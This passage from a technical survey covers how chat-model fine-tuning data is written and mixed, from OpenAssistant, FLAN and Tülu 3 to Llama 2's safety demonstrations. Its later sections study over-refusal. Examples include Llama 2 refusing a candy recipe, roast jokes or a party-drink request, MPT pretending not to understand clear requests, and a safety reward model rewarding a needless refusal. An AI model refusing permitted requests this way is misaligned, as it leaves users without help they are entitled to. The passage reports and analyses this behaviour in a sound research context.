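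LIMA shows that a strong base model can learn an assistant's manner from 1,000 examples, but this doesn't make 1,000 a recommended size for a dataset. Developers who want accurate reasoning or dependable refusals need examples of those things, and often many more of them.

### Who the writers were

If demonstrations mainly teach a style of answering, it matters who wrote them. Of the 270 OpenAssistant contributors who answered a survey, 89.1% were men, and the median age was 26. The project shared the survey on its Discord server, so it probably overrepresents the most active volunteers, a small group who wrote a large share of the data. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the many Spanish messages to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning.

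LIMA's writers were an even smaller group, and they took prompts from their own interests and those of their friends. This makes it easier to keep a consistent style, but it doesn't ensure that people agree on which answers are good. When the researchers compared pairs of answers, the agreement score among them was 78%, slightly below the 82% among crowdworkers.

More people or more detailed rules don't necessarily prevent disagreement about which answers are good. OpenAssistant's guidelines told volunteers to mark down answers that lacked warnings and answers padded with unnecessary details. Two careful people could follow both rules and still disagree about whether to mark down an answer with a long warning.

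Other human-written datasets come with less information about their writers. Dolly has about 15,000 examples in English, which Context Awesome's *awesome instruction dataset* lists as human-generated. Kilcher and colleagues included most of it in their mixture for Falcon. No Robots has 10,000 examples modeled on the InstructGPT demonstrations. Nearly half are requests to generate text, and only 850 are chats. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots* credits "skilled human annotators", but its section on who they were is blank.

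Whether writers are paid may also matter. For *Service registration chatbot* (2020), Molteni, Singh and colleagues asked paid crowdworkers and volunteer users of the service to reword a chatbot's dialogues. The paid workers used a poorer vocabulary and wrote less varied versions, but people's ratings of clarity and suitability did not differ significantly between the two groups. Reviewers who check one message at a time could easily approve a dataset that is repetitive as a whole.

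### Human writers who use language models

Some crowdworkers now use language models to write their text. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a dollar each to summarize medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to recognize ChatGPT's summaries and recorded whether workers pasted text. They estimate that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries.

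The study had only 46 summaries, and ChatGPT is especially convenient for summarizing, so the figure may not apply to writing conversations. The classifier seems reasonably good at recognizing human writing, though, since it labeled all five summaries that workers typed without pasting as human.

The OpenAssistant team expected some contributors to post ChatGPT's answers, so it banned people caught doing this and searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model". Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some generated text probably remains, since anyone can delete such a phrase before posting. Copied answers bring ChatGPT's habits into a dataset that is supposed to show how people would respond, and Gudibande and colleagues' results suggest that a model will readily pick up those habits.

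For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had paid crowdworkers to write text. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed workers using language models, most often because the writing sounded like AI or arrived too quickly. Others may have missed it, and there is no reliable way to detect it. Warnings and blocks on pasting are common, but workers can ignore the warnings and get around the blocks by retyping the text. Of the 44, 25 threw out the suspect answers, but six said they had kept some and treated them like any others.

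## FLAN, InstructDial and Tülu 3: mixing conversations with instruction tasks

Written conversations are expensive, and researchers can't always be sure that a person wrote them. But researchers already had many datasets in which people had done other tasks, such as labeling reviews as positive or negative, or judging whether one sentence follows from another. A model can learn many skills from these datasets, though few of them contain conversations. Developers therefore combine them with dialogue in a *multi-task mixture*, a training set that puts several kinds of data into one text format in chosen proportions.

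### Turning labeled datasets into worded tasks

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, built FLAN from 62 existing datasets and the same base model that Google used for LaMDA. For each dataset they wrote ten templates, which are instructions with gaps filled in from the dataset. For example, a dataset might contain the sentences "A man is playing a guitar" and "A man is playing an instrument", with the second labelled as following from the first. A template could turn this into a question about whether the second sentence must be true if the first one is, with "yes" as the answer to imitate.

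Up to three of the ten templates reversed the task, for example by asking for a movie review with a given sentiment. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, the researchers also listed the options, so that the model would write "yes" rather than another phrase with the same meaning.

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, used the same idea for a model called T0, but asked the research community to write the templates. They encouraged the 36 contributors to vary their style. In one template, the user is a Quora administrator who wants to know whether two questions are duplicates and can be merged.

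Both teams tested their models on kinds of task left out of training. With no examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when the researchers used the template that had worked best in development. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11, with about a sixteenth as many parameters. When Wei and colleagues trained on the same data without the instructions, the model did much worse on new tasks.

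FLAN's training made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, while T0's training helped a model with only 3 billion. Sanh and colleagues, who trained T0, suggest that the more varied wording of their prompts might be one reason. In their tests, going from one template per dataset to an average of 5.7 improved the median score on 8 of 11 datasets, whereas extra templates made almost no difference to FLAN. But the two base models also had different designs and pretraining, so the wording may not be the explanation.

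### One conversation as three training examples

*InstructDial* (Gupta, Jiao and colleagues, 2022) did the same for dialogue, making 48 tasks from 59 datasets. The datasets include three of the four used to fine-tune BlenderBot, as well as Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and SaFeRDialogues.

In one exchange from Empathetic Dialogues, a crowdworker says they have been hearing strange noises at night, and another replies that this is scary and asks what the noises might be. The table shows this exchange in InstructDial's style, with intent labels invented for this example.

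| Task | What the model reads | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Reply generation | The message about the noises and an instruction to write a coherent reply | The second crowdworker's reply |
| Intent detection | The message and the options "share a worry", "make a booking" and "request a refund" | share a worry |
| Safety judgment | The message, the reply, and a question about whether the reply is toxic | no |

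Only the first example trains the model to hold a conversation. The third can use toxic replies too, as LaMDA's judging format did. When several tasks share the same message, the model also has to use the instruction, because the message alone no longer determines the right answer.

Gupta and colleagues added two more tasks for the same purpose. In one, the model chooses the instruction that matches a given input and output. In the other, it predicts whether a given instruction would produce that output.

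InstructDial started from BART0, a small model already trained on general language tasks, and tested it on dialogue tasks left out of training. The last column shows the results after adding up to 5,000 examples of each test task to the training data.

| Task (accuracy) | BART0 | GPT-3 | BART0 after InstructDial | With examples of the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most relevant of four replies | 22.2% | 57.5% | 66.7% | 90.7% |
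| Start a reply with given words | 4.2% | 16.5% | 56.3% | 83.7% |
| Choose the answer to a question | 58.5% | 56.5% | 59.5% | 83.3% |
| Identify how two people are related | 6.3% | 11.5% | 17.8% | 62.7% |
| Check a reply against evidence | 33.7% | 37.3% | 35.6% | 77.4% |

The large gain on starting a reply with given words is probably partly due to similar tasks in training, such as ending a reply with given words. The training set had no tasks closely similar to the last two. The reply-checking task has three possible answers, so 35.6% is barely better than guessing.

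Accuracy at choosing a reply fell from 66.7% to 23.0% without instructions in training, and to 44.5% without the two tasks about instructions. Gupta and colleagues write that the version without instructions did worse on every task, but in their results, it had slightly higher word overlap with the reference replies (30.1 versus 27.8) when the task was to write a reply using background knowledge. Instructions seem to help most when the model has to identify the task.

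Adding more tasks usually helped, but a few made the model worse at rating replies, an effect called *task interference*. Accuracy at choosing an answer also ranged from 52.5% to 75.0% depending on the wording of the instruction.

### Chat templates, caps and turns

A mixture needs a common chat template so that the model can't identify a dataset from its layout. The exact template seems to matter less. Lambert and colleagues (2024) tried five templates while developing Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3. Average test scores ranged from 51.6 to 53.0, with four of the templates within 0.4 points of each other. Changing only the random seed of the finished 8-billion-parameter model moved its average by 0.3, so only the lowest-scoring template looks truly different from the others.

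Next, developers decide how often to draw from each dataset. The simplest method is to draw in proportion to size, but a few huge datasets can then take over. Many developers therefore set a cap, $K$, on how many examples count toward a dataset's share. If dataset $i$ has $n_i$ examples, its share of the samples is

$$p_i = \frac{\min(n_i, K)}{\sum_j \min(n_j, K)}.$$

Wei and colleagues kept at most 30,000 examples from each dataset and set $K$ to 3,000. A dataset of 30,000 examples therefore supplied three times as many samples as a dataset of 1,000, rather than the thirty times as many that proportional sampling would have given. Gupta and colleagues took at most 5,000 examples per task. Sanh and colleagues set a looser limit for T0, counting any dataset of more than 500,000 examples as 500,000 divided by its number of templates.

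Tülu 3 shows why developers need to cap the number of examples they take from each dataset. Lambert and colleagues used 50,000 of the almost 22 million problems in OpenMathInstruct 2, a math collection that made up 94% of all the prompts they considered.

Most converted tasks have one input and one short answer, while a conversation can contain several much longer replies. Their relative weight in training depends on how the software combines the loss. If it averages the loss within each example, a one-token label counts as much as a conversation with 300 tokens of replies. If it sums the loss over all tokens, the conversation can count 300 times as much.

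Lambert and colleagues discovered this distinction through a bug. Their software weighted examples differently depending on how it divided the data into batches. They switched to summing the loss over tokens, which generally worked better. Very short examples may cause other problems. *Nemotron 3 Super*, a 2026 NVIDIA report, describes excluding very short translation samples that had previously made a model worse.

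### Mixing 10,000 dialogues with 990,000 tasks

Suppose a developer has 10,000 crowdworker dialogues and 990,000 task examples, and trains on a million samples. If a dataset has $n$ examples and makes up a share $p$ of $N$ samples, training uses each example $pN/n$ times on average.

| Mixture | Dialogue samples | Uses of each dialogue | Task samples | Uses of each task example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
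| In proportion to size | 10,000 | 1 | 990,000 | 1 |
| Dialogue raised to 20% | 200,000 | 20 | 800,000 | 0.81 |

Proportional sampling makes dialogue 1% of the samples. Raising that share to 20% repeats each dialogue twenty times and leaves at least 190,000 task examples unused. If the software draws every sample independently at random, it misses about 45% of the task examples.

Twenty repetitions might lead the model to memorize particular replies. InstructGPT's demonstration-only model improved in human ratings over 16 passes, but Tülu 3 found no further benefit after two passes. The developer could instead keep only 40,000 task examples and train on 50,000 samples. Dialogue would still make up 20% without repetition, but the other 950,000 task examples would go unused.

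Dialogue's share of samples can also be very different from its share of tokens. Suppose each dialogue has 200 tokens of replies and each task answer has 10. Even with proportional sampling, dialogue supplies 17% of the tokens that count in the loss. Raising dialogue to 20% of samples increases its share of those tokens to 83%. A developer who sums the loss over tokens may therefore need far less oversampling than the number of dialogues suggests.

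Another option is to repeat prompts with different replies. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes using up to 16 model-written solutions for the same math problem. This should make a model less likely to memorize one wording, but doing it with human demonstrations would mean paying people to answer the same message repeatedly.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

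In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) combined FLAN, T0's prompts and other sources into a mixture of 1,836 tasks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on it, then trained others, each with one component removed. The scores below are for MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, with no examples in the prompt.

- The full mixture scored 50.3.
- Without balancing the sources, the score was 45.4.
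- Without reversed tasks, such as writing a question to fit an answer, it was 41.7.
- Without demonstrations of step-by-step reasoning, it was 47.5.
- Without prompts that contain worked examples, it was 47.3.

The last result is surprising because the test prompts had no worked examples either. Longpre and colleagues found that including worked examples in as little as 5% of training prompts could greatly improve results on prompts without them. But on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, removing worked examples from training raised the score from 26.2 to 27.6.

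As the number of training tasks grew, scores on tasks that were in every training set peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, while scores on new tasks kept rising up to the full set for all but the smallest model. A developer who cares about a few known tasks may therefore want a narrower mixture than one who wants a general assistant.

All of these tests have answers that a program can check, so they measure little of a model's conversational ability. OpenAI's contractors had strongly preferred a model trained on written demonstrations to one trained on FLAN when they compared the two on customers' prompts. Tülu 3's tests cover both conversation and tasks with checkable answers. Lambert and colleagues first trained a separate model for each skill to see how well it could perform, then combined the best datasets and adjusted the mixture where the combined model lagged.

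The final Tülu 3 mixture includes 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, with replies from GPT-4. Removing this data reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test, from 12.4 to 7.5. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which a language model rates the chatbot's answer above a reference answer. The model's safety score rose slightly, from 93.1 to 95.2, so the real conversations may have made it a little less cautious.

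Removing the safety data reduced the safety score to 74.7 and barely changed most other scores. Lambert and colleagues conclude that safety is largely independent of other skills. Removing the math data cut the score on school math problems from 76.2 to 64.1.

They also removed synthetic tasks that GPT-4o had written from the perspective of invented characters, such as a machine learning researcher. The score for following exact instructions, like "write three paragraphs", fell from 72.8 to 53.6. But the researchers had designed these tasks around the same 25 types of instruction that the test uses, so the drop may exaggerate how much the data helps with new instructions. Results from Olmo 3 give some support to this concern. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 81.7 on this test but only 27.4 on another with instructions that its developers hadn't used during development. Other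 models also scored much lower on the second test, so part of the gap is because that test is harder.

### What Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 contain

Olmo 3 comes in two main versions. Olmo 3 Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. The table compares Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT mixture with Tülu 3's by number of prompts.

| Type of data | Tülu 3 (939,344 prompts) | Olmo 3 Instruct (2,152,112 prompts) |
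|---|---|---|
| Chat and exact instructions | 15.6% | 20.7% |
| Math | 35.6% | 12.5% |
| Coding | 15.1% | 15.3% |
| Safety | 11.8% | 5.1% |
| Multilingual | 10.6% | 4.6% |
| FLAN, science and tables | 11.2% | 9.2% |
| Logic and reasoning problems | none listed | 21.9% |
| Using software tools | none listed | 10.6% |

Both mixtures include about 90,000 FLAN examples, which make up 9.6% of Tülu 3's and 4.2% of Olmo 3 Instruct's. Some instruction training now happens before fine-tuning. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which covers the previous generation of Olmo models, describes including FLAN in *midtraining*, a stage between the main pretraining and fine-tuning.

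People wrote few of the conversational replies in Tülu 3's training mixture. It has 7,132 examples from OpenAssistant and 9,500 from No Robots, together 1.8% of the mixture. Adding Aya, a multilingual collection that volunteers helped write, brings the total to about 12%. FLAN's answers also come partly from human labels, but they are rarely conversational.

Olmo 3 Instruct uses the same number of OpenAssistant examples, but they now make up only 0.3% of the mixture, which no longer includes No Robots. The mixture for Olmo 3 Think keeps questions written by OpenAssistant volunteers, but the model DeepSeek R1 wrote the replies.

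### The open mixtures of 2026

Recent mixtures rely even more on models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), also from NVIDIA, lists about 791,000 instruction-following examples and 822,000 conversations in which an assistant chooses and uses tools. Several open models, including GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the replies in the tool conversations. The mixture has only 4,000 safety examples, about one for every 200 tool conversations. NVIDIA's researchers took both sets from *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025).

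Other researchers build smaller mixtures from such collections. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes one with 200,000 conversations from NVIDIA's open data. Half are synthetic chats, a quarter are multiple-choice science questions, and a quarter are software repairs. The science and software conversations are all single-turn, so they don't train the model to handle follow-up questions.

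Proportions still vary a lot with the developers' goals. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports that general instruction following makes up 80.1% of the tokens in the mixture for Tucano 2, a Portuguese model, while math makes up 3.1% and coding 0.3%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Olmo 3's, which are shares of prompts.

### When one kind of data harms another

To choose Olmo 3's mixture, its developers tested one kind of data at a time, adding as many as 100,000 examples of it to a base of 100,000 general examples. They ran these tests on the older OLMo 2, so the absolute scores are low.

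| Data added | Chat | Exact instructions | Coding | School math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 61.7 | 23.2 | 30.1 |
| WildChat | 19.2 | 59.7 | 23.2 | 32.2 |
| Safety | 6.8 | 56.0 | 14.0 | 28.2 |
| Exact instructions | 5.5 | 74.1 | 14.6 | 42.2 |
| Math | 5.4 | 54.0 | 18.3 | 39.7 |
| FLAN | 5.8 | 60.3 | 21.3 | 34.7 |

Including WildChat more than tripled the chat score with little loss in other skills. FLAN improved math but not chat, which is consistent with the InstructGPT results. Math data made the model worse at following exact instructions, perhaps because worked solutions rarely have to follow formatting rules.

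The drop in coding after adding safety data seems to contradict Tülu 3's result that safety is independent of other skills. The proportions might explain this, since safety examples were about half of the data in this test, compared with 12% of Tülu 3's mixture. The base models were also different. Each score may come from a single training run, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

A dataset's contribution also depends on what is already in the mixture. In similar tests for Olmo 3 Think, the starting data consisted of reasoning problems, and adding safety examples raised the chat score from 19.0 to 33.0. Those examples may have helped partly because they resembled ordinary requests. Starting Instruct's training with Think's reasoning data raised its average score from 44.5 to 47.8, but its chat score only rose from 27.0 to 27.1.

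Safety data also needs a balance of harmful and harmless instructions. *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) covers models that read documents containing both kinds. Training only on harmful instructions gave the safest model, but it stopped carrying out harmless ones. Training only on harmless instructions had the opposite effect. The model learned to treat each instruction separately only when it was trained on documents that contained both. Lambert and colleagues likewise found that pairing harmful requests with similar harmless ones reduced over-refusal.

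The order of training also matters. *TMS* (2026) reports that ordinary SFT on other tasks weakened safety behavior that models had learned earlier. Similarly, training on polite conversations had undone BlenderBot's tendency to change the subject.

Testing every mixture on a large model would take too much compute. The developers of the Chinese model Ruyi2 instead trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on different mixtures, fitted curves to the results, and used the curves to set the proportions. *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) credits this method with better math, coding, reasoning and dialogue. The method relies on large models responding to a mixture much as small ones do. That may not hold, because in FLAN the same instruction data that helped the largest models made the small ones worse at new tasks.

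## Llama 2: safety demonstrations and needless refusals

Mixtures like Tülu 3's include safety examples, but the right number is hard to find. A model trained on too few may help with almost anything, while one trained on too many may refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones (*over-refusal*). Meta faced this trade-off with Llama 2, a family of open models released in 2023. Two years earlier, OpenAI researchers had found that a very small set of written answers could noticeably change how a model handles sensitive subjects.

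### Eighty answers for GPT-3

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, picked eight sensitive topics, such as health and terrorism, and wrote down the position GPT-3 should take on each. On human looks and character, for example, they wanted it to oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. They drew on US law and international human rights law and don't claim that the positions suit every culture.

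The researchers then wrote 80 questions. Seventy were on broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing, and ten were on sensitive topics where the model had done badly at first. For those ten, they outlined what the answer should convey and a professional writer turned the outline into prose. For example, the answer to what makes a person beautiful was that standards differ between people, cultures and generations. One of the researchers had written the answers herself in an earlier attempt, but the trained model's answers were no better than hers and seemed more biased, so they hired the writer.

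The researchers chose the number of questions after small trials in which punctuation, answer length and success at answering the question mostly leveled off at about 60 examples. Training took two passes over the data.

The largest GPT-3 model answered 40 new questions three times each, both before and after training. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the chosen position, without knowing which model had written it.

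| Topic | GPT-3 | After training on 80 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse, violence and threats | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Human characteristics and behavior | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Politics | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

Only six of the 40 test questions resembled a question in the training set, so the model was doing more than repeating its training answers. Solaiman and Dennison also trained a control model on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. Its toxicity scores fell between those of the other two models, which suggests that well-written text on any subject helps a little. They suspect that the 80 answers work by bringing out what the model learned from similar text in pretraining. If so, the method would work less well for cultures that rarely appear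 in the pretraining text.

The trained model could still get the tone badly wrong. When a test question came from a child whose teacher was abusing them, GPT-3 defended the teacher. The trained model recognized the abuse and suggested telling the police, but it also said the child should be "very grateful" for having a choice.

Every test question was on a sensitive topic, so the ratings couldn't show whether the model had become too cautious about harmless questions. The researchers also checked that it had kept its general skills, but they used tests like arithmetic and word puzzles, which a model is unlikely to refuse.

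### How people wrote Llama 2's demonstrations

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) began with public instruction-tuning data but found that much of it lacked variety and quality, especially for dialogue. They got better results when they replaced millions of these examples with several thousand new ones from data-labeling companies. Models trained on data from different companies varied markedly in quality, so the researchers also had to check the data they bought.

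Candidates for the writing jobs took four tests:

- The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing, and took 50 minutes.
- The second had 42 questions, including some on sensitive topics, and candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers.
- The third asked them to grade and rank replies, and they had to match the researchers' preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions.
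- In the last, they wrote replies to at least six prompts and needed an average score above 4.

Reviewers then read the demonstrations that the successful candidates wrote. They corrected small mistakes themselves and rejected anything that needed major changes.

Each annotator wrote both the prompt and the reply. Some prompts were ordinary requests, such as one for a poem to help remember the first ten chemical elements. For the safety demonstrations, annotators wrote prompts they thought might lead the model to say something unsafe. Their instructions listed risky subjects, including crime, self-harm and medical advice, along with various styles of question. The reply was supposed to address any immediate danger first, then explain the risks, and then add more information if possible. Such replies required more of the writer than BlenderBot's baked-in safe replies, which only changed the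 subject.

In one safety demonstration, the user asks for a brutal roast with swearing. The assistant declines, says that vulgar language is "never acceptable", and recommends constructive feedback. Since the user asked for jokes at their own expense, this demonstration is close to a needless refusal.

### Why Meta stopped at 27,540

Touvron and colleagues stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540, after finding that tens of thousands were enough for good results. They also compared human-written replies with the trained model's on 180 examples, and were surprised to find that the model's were often just as good. They don't report how often, and they did the judging themselves, so this is weak evidence that the model could write as well as the people who wrote its demonstrations. Still, the result led them to put more of their annotation effort into comparing replies, and they eventually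 collected over 1.4 million comparisons.

The Llama 2 paper gives two further reasons for shifting annotation effort from demonstrations to comparisons. First, even skilled annotators write very differently from each other, and SFT teaches a model to imitate the weak replies along with the strong ones. Second, the paper argues that a model trained on demonstrations can't surpass the best writers, while one trained on comparisons can.

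Safety training moved to RLHF even sooner, after only a few thousand demonstrations. By then, the model's safe replies were often more detailed than the average annotator's, so it had little left to learn from more demonstrations of the same kind. More detail isn't always better, though, as ChatGPT's wordiness had shown.

For the safety comparisons, annotators wrote risky prompts and chose the safer of two model replies to each. Both replies were safe in 47% of pairs and both were unsafe in 35%. In the other 18%, only the chosen reply was safe. Two unsafe replies would be useless as demonstrations, but a reward model can still learn from them which one is worse.

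The researchers trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness because the two goals can conflict. An explanation of how fraudsters set up a Ponzi scheme scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to help someone sell cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

### From written replies to selected ones

Meta also used the reward models to make new demonstrations without human writers. In *rejection sampling*, the model generates several replies to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developers fine-tune the model on the best one. LaMDA's researchers had selected demonstrations similarly, but from online conversations between people.

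Early rounds of Llama 2's RLHF used only rejection sampling, and later ones added PPO. At first, each new version learned only from the previous version's replies, and the third version got worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best replies from all earlier versions to the training data fixed this.

Meta also used a method called *context distillation* to make safety demonstrations:

1. The researchers put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a risky prompt.
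2. The model wrote a reply, which was usually safer than it would have been without the instruction.
3. They removed the instruction and trained the model to give that reply to the prompt alone.

Adding the safety instruction sometimes replaced a good answer with a vague one. When a user asked whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because Republicans are fat and lazy, the model originally said no and explained that the symbol came from a cartoon by Thomas Nast. With the instruction, it lectured the user about stereotypes and never mentioned the cartoon. The researchers therefore kept a new reply only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

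A year later, models were generating most of Meta's fine-tuning data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes sampling 10 to 30 replies to each annotator-written prompt and training on the one the reward model scored highest. People still compared replies and sometimes edited the better one, but they wrote only a small part of the data from scratch.

In early rounds, model-written data had too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies, so the researchers identified overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and limited how often they appeared. Training the largest Llama 3 model on its own coding answers didn't help and could make it worse. The researchers then ran each program, gave the model any error messages and let it try again. They kept only dialogues whose final code passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision.

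### What experts write now

Software can check whether a program runs, but there's no comparable test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 Chinese article from 凤凰网, reports that AI companies have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to create such tests. Many of these professionals work through Mercor, which was valued at $10 billion in 2025 and says that about 30,000 of them use its platform each week.

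The article follows Katya (a pseudonym), a content marketer who lost work to AI and joined a Mercor project with several hundred others. They made up questions that users might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then listed detailed criteria for an ideal answer. Each task took hours. The ideal answers are demonstrations much like those that InstructGPT's contractors wrote. The criteria are newer, and developers can use them to judge other answers to the same question.

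Mercor paused the project two days after Katya started and soon cancelled it. Her next job was rating conversations between chatbots and real users.

The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) also describes start-ups paying white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the people doing this work include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. They may know their subjects better than the crowdworkers who chatted for BlenderBot, but when a project ends within days, they have little time to learn its guidelines.

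### Adding safety examples to an instruction set

Developers have to decide how many of the demonstration replies should be refusals, whether people or models write them. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested different numbers of safety examples, adding between 100 and 2,000 to the 20,000 general instructions used to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The safety prompts came from people who had tried to provoke an Anthropic chatbot. GPT-3.5 rewrote their questions as instructions and wrote the safe replies, most of which were refusals, and the researchers checked the replies by hand.

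Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe replies to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 100 examples made its replies somewhat less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 (about 2% to 5% of the training set) made them much less harmful.

The researchers also tested 50 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" A model trained with 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of its training set, responded too cautiously to more than half of these prompts.

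Ordinary tests didn't reveal the needless refusals. The model's score on a set of yes-or-no questions was 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000, and its score on a general chat test rose slightly. A developer who looked only at those scores and the harm scores would conclude that adding safety examples had no downside.

The wording of the safe replies matters too. Bianchi and colleagues tested MPT-7B-Chat, whose training data included conversations in which the assistant avoids harmful requests by pretending not to understand them. The model often did the same, asking users to rephrase malicious instructions that were clear. They also tested Guanaco, a model trained on some of the conversations written by OpenAssistant volunteers. It gave unsafe replies to 24 of the 50 malicious instructions but not to the rest, so the volunteers' conversations probably included some useful refusals.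 Sometimes it warned that a request might be illegal and then helped anyway.

Safety fine-tuning can also be shallow, because what a model learns from one kind of prompt may not carry over fully to another.

In a similar but larger experiment at Meta, Touvron and colleagues kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added up to 100,000 safety examples. As they added more, the model handled risky prompts much better and its average helpfulness score stayed about the same. With all the safety data, it needlessly refused only eight ordinary prompts, or about 0.05%. But on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, needless refusals rose from 15% to 27% as safety data increased.

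Most users would rarely notice needless refusals, but someone whose work or hobby involves alarming words could run into them constantly. Llama 2 refused to give a recipe for Christmas crack, a kind of candy, because it treated the name as a reference to a drug. When someone asked how to make "a bomb drink" for a party, it replied that making one would be illegal and dangerous.

The change was gradual. The researchers asked for jokes to use at a comedy roast:

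| Share of the safety data used | Reply |
|---|---|
| None | Jokes |
| 1% and 10% | Jokes, with a reminder not to hurt anyone |
| 25% | A refusal, followed by some mild jokes |
| 50% and 100% | A refusal with advice about being respectful |

The reward models' scores suggest that safety training can encourage needless refusals. In one test, the model had to play a woman who thinks pineapple on pizza is "an abomination" and respond to an invitation to get a slice after work. The version trained on half the safety data accepted cheerfully and complained about pineapple. The version trained on all of it declined and objected to the word "abomination". The safety reward model scored the second reply higher than the first, at 0.70 compared with 0.44, while the helpfulness reward model's score dropped from 0.81 to 0.04. Training on the safety score alone would therefore have reinforced the needless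 refusal.

### How alarming words come to trigger refusals

SFT trains a model to predict the reply from the prompt, and a single word can be enough to predict a refusal. Suppose a training set has 200 harmful requests containing the word "kill", all with refusals, and only two harmless ones, with normal answers. A model that predicts a refusal whenever the prompt contains "kill" will be right 99% of the time. If it gives refusals a probability of 0.99 in those cases, its average loss on the choice between refusing and answering is about 0.06. Learning the difference between killing a person and killing weeds could reduce the loss by no more than that, so training puts little pressure on the model to learn it.

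Now suppose the developers add 198 harmless requests that also contain "kill", such as how to kill time at an airport, and answer them normally. Half the requests containing "kill" now have refusals and half have answers. A model that uses only that word can do no better than to give each a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. To get a lower loss, it has to use the rest of the sentence.

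Real models use many cues at once, but tests on harmless prompts suggest they make the same kind of mistake. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues built a set of such prompts for *XSTest* (2023) and attributed the needless refusals they found to models' oversensitivity to certain words. In one configuration, Llama 2 called a question about how to blow up a balloon "not meaningful" and didn't answer it, though in another it explained how.

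Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, found that models also learn to associate refusals with harmless wording that appears in harmful training requests. If many of those requests began with "Write a step-by-step guide", for example, a model might become more likely to refuse a request for a guide to baking bread. Developers who add contrasting prompts only for alarming words like "kill" and "bomb" could miss these triggers. Xue and colleagues propose accounting for them during safety fine-tuning.

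Bianchi and colleagues likewise suspect that their model became over-cautious partly because its training set had too few harmless prompts that look harmful. They didn't test this by adding more, but the Tülu 3 team used such prompts and found that they reduced over-refusal.

### Over-refusal since Llama 2

Needless refusals continued after Llama 2. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that safety fine-tuning can block over 95% of unsafe prompts on some benchmarks, but it also shows Llama 3.2 1B, a small, later Meta model, refusing a harmless request. Programmers can also run into needless refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program but contains the phrase "how to kill a python".

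Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models' internal representations don't clearly separate malicious prompts from harmless ones that look similar (*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*). This fits the idea that models rely on surface cues.

*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) found that when models refuse a harmless request, words that would begin a normal answer are still among the likely next tokens. The paper uses this finding in a method that needs no further training, in which software raises or lowers the probability of refusing as the model writes, depending on the request. Across five benchmarks, this reduced refusals of harmless requests by 10.35% on average and increased refusals of malicious ones by 0.13%. Many needless refusals remained, so the method is more useful as an addition to better training data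 than as a replacement.

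## ORPO and CRINGE: what adding bad examples changes

Adding harmless prompts that look harmful helps a model learn when to refuse, but the model still trains only on replies it should imitate. Developers can also train it on replies it shouldn't give. LaMDA used such replies only to learn to judge drafts, while unlikelihood training, CRINGE and ORPO make the model less likely to produce them.

### Rejected replies become more likely too

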